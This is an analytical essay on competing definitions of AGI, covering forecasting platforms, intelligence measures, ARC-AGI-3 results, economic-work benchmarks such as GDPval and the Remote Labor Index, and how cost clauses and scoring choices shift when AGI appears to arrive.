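The superforecasters seem to have thought that a system could pass these tests without transforming the world. Those who answered the tournament's question thought a system would probably pass all four tests by 2060. But in a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of only 13% that by 2070 AI would be a cheap and full substitute for human labour, or would transform the world to a comparable degree. The two groups only partly overlap and the survey offered no reward for accuracy, but these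 differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

These answers are now mainly of historical interest. The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and machines have since passed the knowledge test. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with the progress of the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and experts less. His review doesn't cover the tournament's question, and the date could still turn out to be late, but his findings make the superforecasters' 5% chance of a date before 2035 look much too low.

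### The forecast since 2022

Most of the figures below come from dated copies of Metaculus' pages. The 2022 figure is the one Hadshar reports.

| Date of snapshot | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | – |
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
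| February 2026 | about April 2033 | – |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | – |
| 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The median moved about ten years closer between the tournament and early 2025, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first models trained to reason at length. It then moved more than three years further away between February and October 2025. The February copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,499 forecasters, compared with about 1,800 in October, so newcomers may account for part of the change. In February 2025 the community also put a one-in-four chance on a date before 10 October 2026, but the question was still open when that day passed.

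By late October 2026 the median forecast was 8 November 2030, 22 months earlier than in March. Over the previous year the lower quartile had moved about seven months earlier, from October 2028 to March 2028, while the upper quartile had moved almost nine years earlier, from June 2045 to October 2036. The community had become only a little more confident that a system would qualify very soon, but much less inclined to think it would take another twenty years.

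It is uncertain how much of this reflects views about robots. Metaculus lets users vote on the factors that could affect a forecast. On Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the question page, a Chinese war over Taiwan had 84 votes and strict American regulation of AI companies had 52. Both would affect AI as a whole, not car assembly in particular.

Another Metaculus forecast from October 2026 is some evidence that people expect AI to meet the strong criteria later than it gains other abilities. Its 357 forecasters gave a median of 28 months between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one, with quartiles of 8 and 117 months. Added to the weak question's median of September 2027, that would put superintelligence in about January 2030, ten months before the strong question's median. The calculation is rough, because it adds medians from different groups of people and the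 28-month estimate has a wide spread. But superintelligence coming first would make some sense if forecasters expect software to improve faster than robots, or doubt that anyone will promptly build the car and assemble the judges.

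## Defining AGI by breadth of mental ability

Many researchers would leave out the model car, because they think of AGI as a range of mental abilities. On this view, a machine with all the mental abilities of an educated adult is AGI even if it has no hands and no effect on the economy. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) ignores commercial success because narrow technologies such as the iPhone have earned billions without being generally intelligent. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that legal or social obstacles could keep a capable machine out of work, in which case its earnings would not reflect its abilities.

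### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

The most general proposal does not mention people at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a single scale for humans, dogs, robots and chatbots. They define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess. The total reward from any one environment cannot exceed 1. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is then:

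Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the environment's complexity in bits, roughly the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity, then adds up the results for every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

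Some environments must count more than others, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests also reward this preference. A sensible person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58.

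The measure gives low scores to specialized systems. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere, so it ranks below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by generating random programs, using them as environments and weighting the agent's results by program length. Legg and Veness later tried to turn the measure into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The ranking of agents also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. If a translator between two languages takes 20 bits, switching languages can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to about a million, which may reverse the order of two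 agents. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The environments people care about, such as a hospital or a courtroom, may not have short descriptions.

The larger problem for forecasting is that the scale doesn't show which score counts as human level. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would fall on it, and suspected that some learning algorithms might do about as well as people, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing the senses. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses their score as a formal account of intelligence but defines "AGI" by comparison with people.

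### DeepMind's levels

That comparison comes from Morris and colleagues, eight researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg. Their paper "Levels of AGI" rates a system on how well it performs compared with people and on whether it is narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and asking for help when needed.

| Level | Performance on most tasks | Narrow examples | General examples |
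|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None |

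The examples date from 2023. ChatGPT could write short essays at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging overall because it was still weak at mathematics and unreliable on facts. When they revised the paper in September 2025, they renamed the fourth level (formerly "Virtuoso"). They did not change the examples, so the empty cells are not evidence about the models of late 2026.

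Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches what most people have meant by AGI. This bar is higher than it sounds because they compare the machine only with adults who have the relevant skill. A typical adult would not qualify, because she matches the median skilled person in only a few skills and has no training in law, bookkeeping or Portuguese. *From AGI to ASI* adopts this level as its definition of AGI but omits the word "skilled", describing it as "roughly median human-level intelligence". In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd defends the comparison with skilled people because employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random.

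Morris and colleagues decline to list the tasks that would test a system against their levels, or to say what share of them it must pass. They expect that share to be very high but below 100%, since people have gaps too. They would like a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Under their scheme, a critic can easily show that a system is not AGI by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't, but showing that it is AGI takes a long search that finds no important failures. A forecasting question built on the levels would therefore need a panel to decide when the search had gone on long enough.

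DeepMind's table is also weak because it has only two columns, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and would use five degrees of generality instead, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. A machine that could do all of a programmer's work and little else would fit badly in either column.

### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

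Hendrycks and colleagues supply the list of tasks that Morris and colleagues left out. The group of 33 includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. They take ten areas from it, each worth ten points, and count a machine with all 100 points as AGI.

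| Area | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip under several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding a number | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
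| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that borrowing the areas from psychology prevents developers from choosing ones that suit their product. It also notes that Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it or has to act on its own initiative. The grading is also fairly loose. The tasks are descriptions with examples, and anyone can mark a system by hand, so two markers may reach different totals.

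Equal weights have drawn the most criticism. A model with full marks in nine areas but no long-term memory storage would score 90 out of 100, even though it would start every morning knowing nothing about the previous day's work. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case themselves, call the condition a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a machine with no lasting memory can still collect nine points for being fast. The weights within areas are also odd, with one point for drawing circles quickly with a mouse and two for all of calculus.

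*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the simple average and proposes a measure that accounts for how balanced the abilities are. One familiar way to penalise gaps is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The forgetful model would then get zero instead of 90%. But GPT-5 would also get zero, and a single point for memory would lift it to 49%, although the model would have barely changed. On the simple average, the same point moves it from 57% to 58%.

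The weights matter less for forecasting than this dispute suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues place AGI at 100%, and whatever the weights, a system needs full marks in every area to reach that score. As with other definitions that list several tests, the date of AGI therefore depends on when a system passes the last one. The threshold is also very high, since they say that 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested, not merely someone with a college degree.

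The weights do matter when extrapolating from the total scores. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, reaches 100% in early 2029. None of the 30 points gained between them came from memory storage, so the line can't be used to predict when machines will acquire it. The line is also based on only two scores, which Hendrycks and colleagues give on the project's website. They do not seem to have published an official score for any later model.

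Anyone doing a new scoring would have to decide what counts as memory. Developers give models very long inputs, searchable files and notes that carry over from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use one ability to make up for the lack of another. They think long inputs are too expensive and unwieldy for work that builds up over weeks, and suggest a component that keeps adjusting the model as it learns. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a definition should concern what a system can do and not how it does it. If a system with saved notes reliably remembers a client's preferences a month later, it is hard to see why the notes should disqualify it, especially as people use notes too. Testing, rather than the definition, should settle whether such notes work well enough in practice.

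### Skill per unit of experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two programs play a game equally well, but one needed an hour of practice and the other a century, the first is more intelligent by this standard. Chollet thinks a list of skills measures the wrong thing. With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task, so a high score may reflect the training rather than the machine's intelligence.

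ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its puzzles have to be new to the machine, because past practice would hide how fast it learns. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the third version, describes how a developer could make even new puzzles familiar by generating millions of similar ones and training on the solutions. The foundation believes this has happened, by accident or design. As evidence, it points to Google's Gemini 3, which used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour.

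ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has a few controls and sees a 64-by-64 board of coloured cells. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge of the world would not help. To test how well people do, the foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 per game solved, and had one attempt at each game.

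The score depends on the number of actions the machine takes. For each level, the foundation divides a human baseline by the machine's count and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, which a player might pass by luck.

The foundation kept a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished, so its statement that people can solve 100% of the games does not mean that every person can. The baseline for a level is roughly the median performance of those who completed it, so people who got stuck do not lower it. A typical visitor to the testing centre would score well below 100%.

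### What GPT-6 Astra's scores mean

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Chollet said that a rapid rise would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In less than six months, scores rose to 62.7% and 99.9%, the two results for Astra in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September.

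Astra got the lower score in the standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model decides to keep. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long sessions. It was cheaper too, because a model that retains its earlier reasoning does not have to repeat it. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. She adds that news reports had compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. In that same harness, Astra's 62.7% is still about eight times Sol's score.

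Her title goes too far, however. ARC Prize originally objected to harnesses that contain a human's solution to the puzzles. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's harness worked on almost every game in a hidden set of 55, and ARC Prize describes it as supplying memory but no strategy. People taking the test keep their train of thought between moves, so the 99.9% is probably the fairer score to compare with theirs. The lower figure shows how much worse Astra does when it has to rely on its own notes.

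Even so, Constantin reports that ARC Prize does not claim to have found AGI. Its definition requires a system to learn any skill a person can, but the benchmark tests only one kind of skill, playing short turn-based games with a few controls. Each version is meant to measure the "residual gap" between machines and people, and the foundation expects to need new versions as machines improve. A full score means this version no longer detects a gap, though another test might.

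The foundation's 2026 competition supports this caution. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-3, an open-source program that can run offline, scored 72.56%. Astra scored lower with the standard harness, though on a different set of games, yet few people would call a program built for a puzzle contest more general than Astra. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a provider's harness.

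ARC Prize's position creates a problem for forecasters. If every perfect score leads to a harder test, the series can only ever show that AGI has not arrived. In practice, the series would end when its designers could no longer invent a task that people learn faster than machines, but nobody has written that down as a condition with a date.

The two definitions also give very different weight to the same result. Hendrycks and colleagues place ARC puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, a category in which GPT-5 lost only three points. Full marks there would have raised its total from 57% to 60%, but Chollet considers this kind of learning the core of intelligence.

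### Minimal AGI and Einstein's standard

DeepMind's co-founders set different thresholds for AGI. Shane Legg, one of them, uses "Minimal AGI" for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The news site Digg reported that on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reserves "AGI" for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hardly anyone could pass this test, so it measures the best human thinking rather than ordinary breadth. It would also be hard to run fairly, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train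 on, and a failure might only show a shortage of data.

Todd quotes Hassabis as saying in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years. By October, according to the Free Press Journal, he expected it within two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029. His date is only a year or two after the one Legg's odds imply, even though the two standards are far apart. Both men seem to expect machines to go from ordinary to exceptional ability very quickly.

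### Whether AGI already exists

In February 2026 Nature published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, who argued that AGI already exists. They reasoned that nobody expects one person to master every subject or never make mistakes, so it is unfair to demand this of a machine. This is a good objection to Hassabis's standard and to any definition that requires perfection.

An earlier version of this definition appeared in 2023, when the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig called the language models of the day AGI because they could discuss almost anything and attempt almost any task. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough without performance, so a model that does mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet general in the sense that matters. That reply was strong in 2023 but is much weaker now that models prove famous conjectures.

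Chollet's definition provided a better counterexample. A month after the Nature comment, the leading models scored 0.5% or less on games that members of the public had solved without instructions. Morris and colleagues hold that a claim of AGI is disproved if the system fails even a few tasks that people can typically do. By that rule, the comment was premature. But Astra removed that counterexample in September, and critics have had to look for others. Forrester complains in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that Marcus, who helped write the 2025 definition, now bases his argument on ten requirements from a bet, several of which are closer to requirements for superintelligence.

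Memory is a better objection than most of those ten, because almost every person has it and Hendrycks and colleagues named it before the current models existed. Their test is to tell a machine something today and see whether it uses the information, unprompted, weeks later. A tester could find out whether Astra would pass with its saved notes, but the answer would still depend on whether the notes count as part of the machine.

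## Defining AGI by paid work, jobs replaced and cost

Under many definitions of AGI, a machine is general enough once it can do what people do for a living. These definitions reflect what an employer wants to know, which is whether the machine will do the work, how well, and for how much. An employer has little reason to care whether the machine's saved notes count as part of its memory.

This approach doesn't require anyone to invent a list of tasks, because the economy already contains a long and varied one. It also suits the many people who want a date for AGI because they worry about jobs. But "doing people's work" can mean several things that may happen decades apart, and the best-known definition doesn't specify which.

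### OpenAI's definition, word by word

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition matters more than most because OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and because its contract with Microsoft also referred to AGI. AGI has since become less prominent in how OpenAI describes itself. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in 2026 deal increasingly with the present.

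The charter doesn't say how long a system must work on its own, or how much help it may receive, to count as "**highly autonomous**". Most uses of AI fall between a program that needs a person to check every page, which is not highly autonomous, and one that runs a company for a year, which clearly is. The charter also uses the plural "systems", so a collection of specialised machines might qualify, although Metaculus' questions rule this out.

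"**Outperform humans**" could refer to quality, speed or both, and the comparison could be with an average worker, the best worker or a worker who uses AI. Under the last comparison, a system wouldn't outperform humans if a person working with it did even slightly better than the system alone. The charter doesn't mention cost, so a system that did everyone's work at a hundred times the wage would count.

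**"Most"** has to mean more than half of something, such as hours, wages or the number of tasks, and the choice can affect whether a system qualifies. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, and that these tasks take up 34% of working hours. If the three-quarters is also a share of hours, physical work makes up about 45% of the total and everything else about 55%. A system that did all the non-physical work would qualify if work is measured in hours, but if it failed at a tenth of that work, its share would fall to just under half. It would probably qualify more easily if work is measured in wages, since the workers most exposed to robots tend to earn less. A count of tasks depends on how finely each job is divided. If an official list splits nursing into forty tasks and truck driving into ten, nursing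 counts four times as much.

**Economically valuable work.** Some valuable work, such as caring for one's own children, is unpaid. The value of a job can also change. Once a machine does it cheaply, the price of that work falls, and people move to work that machines still do badly. Read literally, the definition might never apply, because people would always be doing most of the work that still earned a wage. Fixing the list of jobs as of a particular year would solve this, but the charter doesn't name a year.

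These gaps have made it hard to settle disputes about particular models. Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, because the model could not do some useful things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. That example alone doesn't refute Ball, since a system could fail at it and still do "most" work. But she attributed the failure to weak learning on the job and inflexible long-term memory, which would hold a system back in many other occupations.

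Ten months later, AI still had trouble running a vending machine business. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a disappointing result for Claude Fable 5.2 on Vending-Bench, which simulates such a business. The model placed small orders without bulk discounts, paid 40% more for its stock, and treated supplier failures as possible traps. It had correctly identified the simulation as a test, so the result may understate how well it would run a real business.

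### Tasks, jobs, replacement and growth

People who argue about AI and work often conflate AI's ability to do tasks, its ability to fill whole jobs, the actual replacement of workers, and the effect on economic growth.

For example, a machine that prepares tax returns can do one of an accountant's tasks. To fill the job, it would also have to chase clients for receipts, remember last year's dispute with the tax office, and notice when a figure looks wrong. Even then, firms might keep their accountants because the law requires a licensed person's signature or because clients prefer a person. And even if every firm replaced them, the wider economy might hardly change. If accountants earn 1% of national income, replacing them at no cost would free enough labour for a one-time rise in output of roughly 1%.

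The share of tasks that a machine can do is also a poor predictor of how many workers it will replace. If it does the work that fills 90% of an accountant's hours, she can handle ten times as many clients, because each one takes a tenth as much of her time. A firm with a fixed number of clients then needs a tenth as many accountants, but if lower prices bring in ten times as many clients, it needs the same number of accountants as before. The firm can do without accountants only if the machine does all of their work.

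Forecasters who care mainly about the effect on society use the term "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, introduced it in 2016 for AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. One measurable version of this definition requires the growth rate of the world economy to rise tenfold, from about 3% a year to about 30%. The economy would then double in under three years instead of 23.

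Transformative AI doesn't have to be AGI, since a system that automated scientific research could transform the economy while being unable to teach a class of seven-year-olds. And an AGI that could do every job might change little if governments kept it out of most of them. A threshold based on economic growth also can't provide advance warning, because the statistics would show the change only after it had begun.

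### HLMI and full automation of labour

Surveys of AI researchers use two definitions based on ability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Some of them estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were asked to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore aspects of tasks "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury.

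Other respondents estimated the date of full automation of labour (FAOL). The survey counted an occupation as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and gave the same instructions about juries and feasibility. FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that engineers could build machines to do every one of them to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people.

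Both are far stricter than OpenAI's definition, since a single task or occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay meeting them. They include physical work, so plumbing counts as much as programming. Taken literally, they also exclude a machine that does a job exactly as well as a person at a hundredth of the cost, because they require the machine to do the job better.

In another respect they are less demanding than most definitions of AGI, because neither requires one machine to do everything. FAOL would be satisfied if it were possible to build a specialised machine for each kind of job, even if nobody built them. Labour could therefore be fully automatable without any machine that Chollet, or Hendrycks and colleagues, would call generally intelligent.

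The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues put HLMI and FAOL about seventy years apart, even though the two look almost equivalent. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues observe that achieving HLMI seems to mean that FAOL has already arrived or is close. They don't know why the forecasts differ so much. Perhaps respondents think of a "task" as something short and well defined, such as labelling an image, and of an "occupation" as something less predictable, such as a surgeon's work.

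### The Forecasting Research Institute's definition

A newer definition sets numerical thresholds for quality, coverage and cost. It comes from a survey of AI experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes. AGI there is a commercially available AI system that meets both of these criteria:

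- It "can outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", across all sectors and based on 2025 performance. It must do so on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform".
- It has an "inference cost no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor". Inference cost is the cost of running the system, as opposed to training it.

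| Definition | Work covered | Standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not mentioned |
| HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Below human cost |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Below human cost |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At most five times human cost |

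The reference to 2025 keeps the standard from changing over time. The comparison is always with that year's professionals (some of whom already used chatbots), even if people later move to other jobs or AI makes them much better at their work.

The definition is demanding because it applies to every occupation. A system that can do 99% of the tasks in all but one occupation and 85% in the last one fails, so the date AGI arrives depends on the hardest occupation, as it depends on the hardest test in Metaculus's lists. But within an occupation, the 10% of tasks a system can fail may include the most important one. Much of a judge's work consists of reading, summarising and drafting, so a system might pass without being able to decide a difficult case.

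The institute also summarises its definition in a footnote as a commercial system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This summary requires higher performance than the full definition, because the best person in a field is well above the 90th percentile, but it omits the cost limit and the requirement to cover every occupation.

The panel's answers suggest that many of its experts expect AI to transform society before it meets this definition. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would have an impact at least comparable to agriculture's. Their median answers on AGI imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough, partly because the AGI question also requires most of the panel to agree that AGI exists.

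### What a cost clause changes

If a professional who earns $60 an hour takes two hours to do a task, the human cost is $120, and the institute's clause allows a system to cost up to $600. A system that costs $300 passes this test but fails the "more cheaply" test in HLMI and FAOL. An employer would keep the professional unless the system's work was enough better or faster to be worth another $180. AGI as the institute defines it could therefore be on sale before most employers had a financial reason to use it.

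The looser limit makes sense if prices are falling quickly. If the cost of running the system halves every year, $300 drops below $120 in about 16 months, and $600, the most the looser limit allows, does so in about two years and four months. The choice between the two clauses then moves the date by at most that long. If costs stopped falling, a system could meet the looser limit and never drop below $120.

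The result also depends on whose wages count. If a freelancer in a poorer country does the same two-hour task for $15 an hour, the human cost is $30 and the limit is $150, so the $300 system fails. The institute's phrase "equivalent human labor" doesn't specify a country.

Inference cost also leaves out the cost of mistakes. Imagine a cheaper system that costs $30 to run on the $120 task and gets it right half the time. A person spends half an hour checking each result, which costs another $30, and redoes the failures for $120. The average cost is:

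$30 + $30 + 0.5 × $120 = $120

The employer saves nothing, even though running the system costs only a quarter as much as paying a human. At these prices, the system has to succeed more than half the time to be worth using. The institute limits this problem by requiring the system to outperform a strong professional on 90% of tasks, but doesn't specify how consistently it must do so.

For physical work, cost can matter more than ability. Anthropic found that robots can already do most physical tasks, though mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. This is a serious obstacle to meeting the definitions of HLMI and FAOL, which require machines to do physical work more cheaply than people. It doesn't affect the institute's definition, which covers only non-physical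 tasks.

### GDPval

OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark to measure how close AI is to doing paid work. It covers the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP and, as Epoch AI explains, the five highest-earning mainly digital occupations in each. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. The tasks involve producing documents, spreadsheets, presentations and similar work. A task takes an expert seven hours on average, and some take several weeks.

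An expert in the field scores a model by comparing its work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and recording a win, a tie or a loss. In the first results, from 2025, experts preferred the work of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, in 47% of cases, according to the Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree*. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025.

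That figure is a year old, and current models are much stronger. Mowshowitz's review mentions a newer variant, GDPval-AA, on which Claude Opus 5.5 still led Fable 5.2 in November 2026. But GDPval-AA ranks models against each other, so it doesn't measure how often either would beat a human professional such as an accountant.

Taken at face value, 70.9% satisfies the "most" in OpenAI's charter, at least for these tasks. It is further from meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, because an average across 44 occupations can be high even if the system does poorly in one of them, and beating the professional who did a task is easier than beating one at the 90th percentile. The public leaderboard reports one rate for wins alone and another for wins and ties combined, and the difference matters because a system that ties with a person has not outperformed them.

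### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gave very different results. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the developers collected 550 completed projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork and kept 240, including 3D models, architectural plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The developers excluded physical labour, work that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take a long time to appear.

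An AI agent receives the original brief and input files and has to deliver the finished project. Three trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and 46 co-authors, 2025) published the first results, in which the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much higher rates in July 2026, and *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the figures that Anthropic published in November.

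| System | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The best score has doubled about every three months. That pace cannot last much longer, since another doubling would take the score to 83% and the next would take it past 100%. Part of the early growth came from better harnesses and larger budgets. For the July results, the developers added a second agent that criticised each piece of work until it accepted the work or the money ran out.

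GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The Windfall Trust attributes such gaps partly to the briefs, because GDPval's are detailed while freelance clients leave much unsaid. The kind of work also differs, and language models are better at writing a report than at building a 3D model of a ring. In early tests on the Remote Labor Index, 46% of the failed projects contained amateurish work and 36% were incomplete. In one of GPT-5.5's failures, a bathroom design, the model made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed.

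A human evaluator can catch this by opening the file, but an AI judge may miss it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score human evaluators gave it. Automated grading could therefore make AGI appear to arrive earlier in a forecasting question based on such tests.

Whether a system can do "most" paid work also depends on whether the work is counted by project or by value. The projects in the index have a median price of $200 and a total value of $143,991. A system that completed the cheapest half would earn at most 120 × $200 = $24,000, or 17% of the total. Scale Labs therefore reports dollars earned as well as the automation rate.

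The cost limits are stricter than the Forecasting Research Institute's. In July the developers allowed most models $50 per project and Fable 5 $150, whereas the Institute's limit of five times the median human price would be $1,000. The higher limit might raise the scores, since the Center for AI Safety found that larger budgets led to better work. It probably wouldn't raise them much, because the developers chose limits that the agents would not often reach.

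Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is still below half, so no listed system does "most" of this work. On GDPval, a model passed 50% a year ago. Whether AI has met OpenAI's definition for remote digital work therefore depends on which sample of that work is used in the test.

### From tasks to whole jobs

Even a perfect score on either benchmark would not show that AI could fill these jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to accompany real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained to show that AI can automate a whole profession. An employee often has to find out what the task is, whom to ask, and what happened last time.

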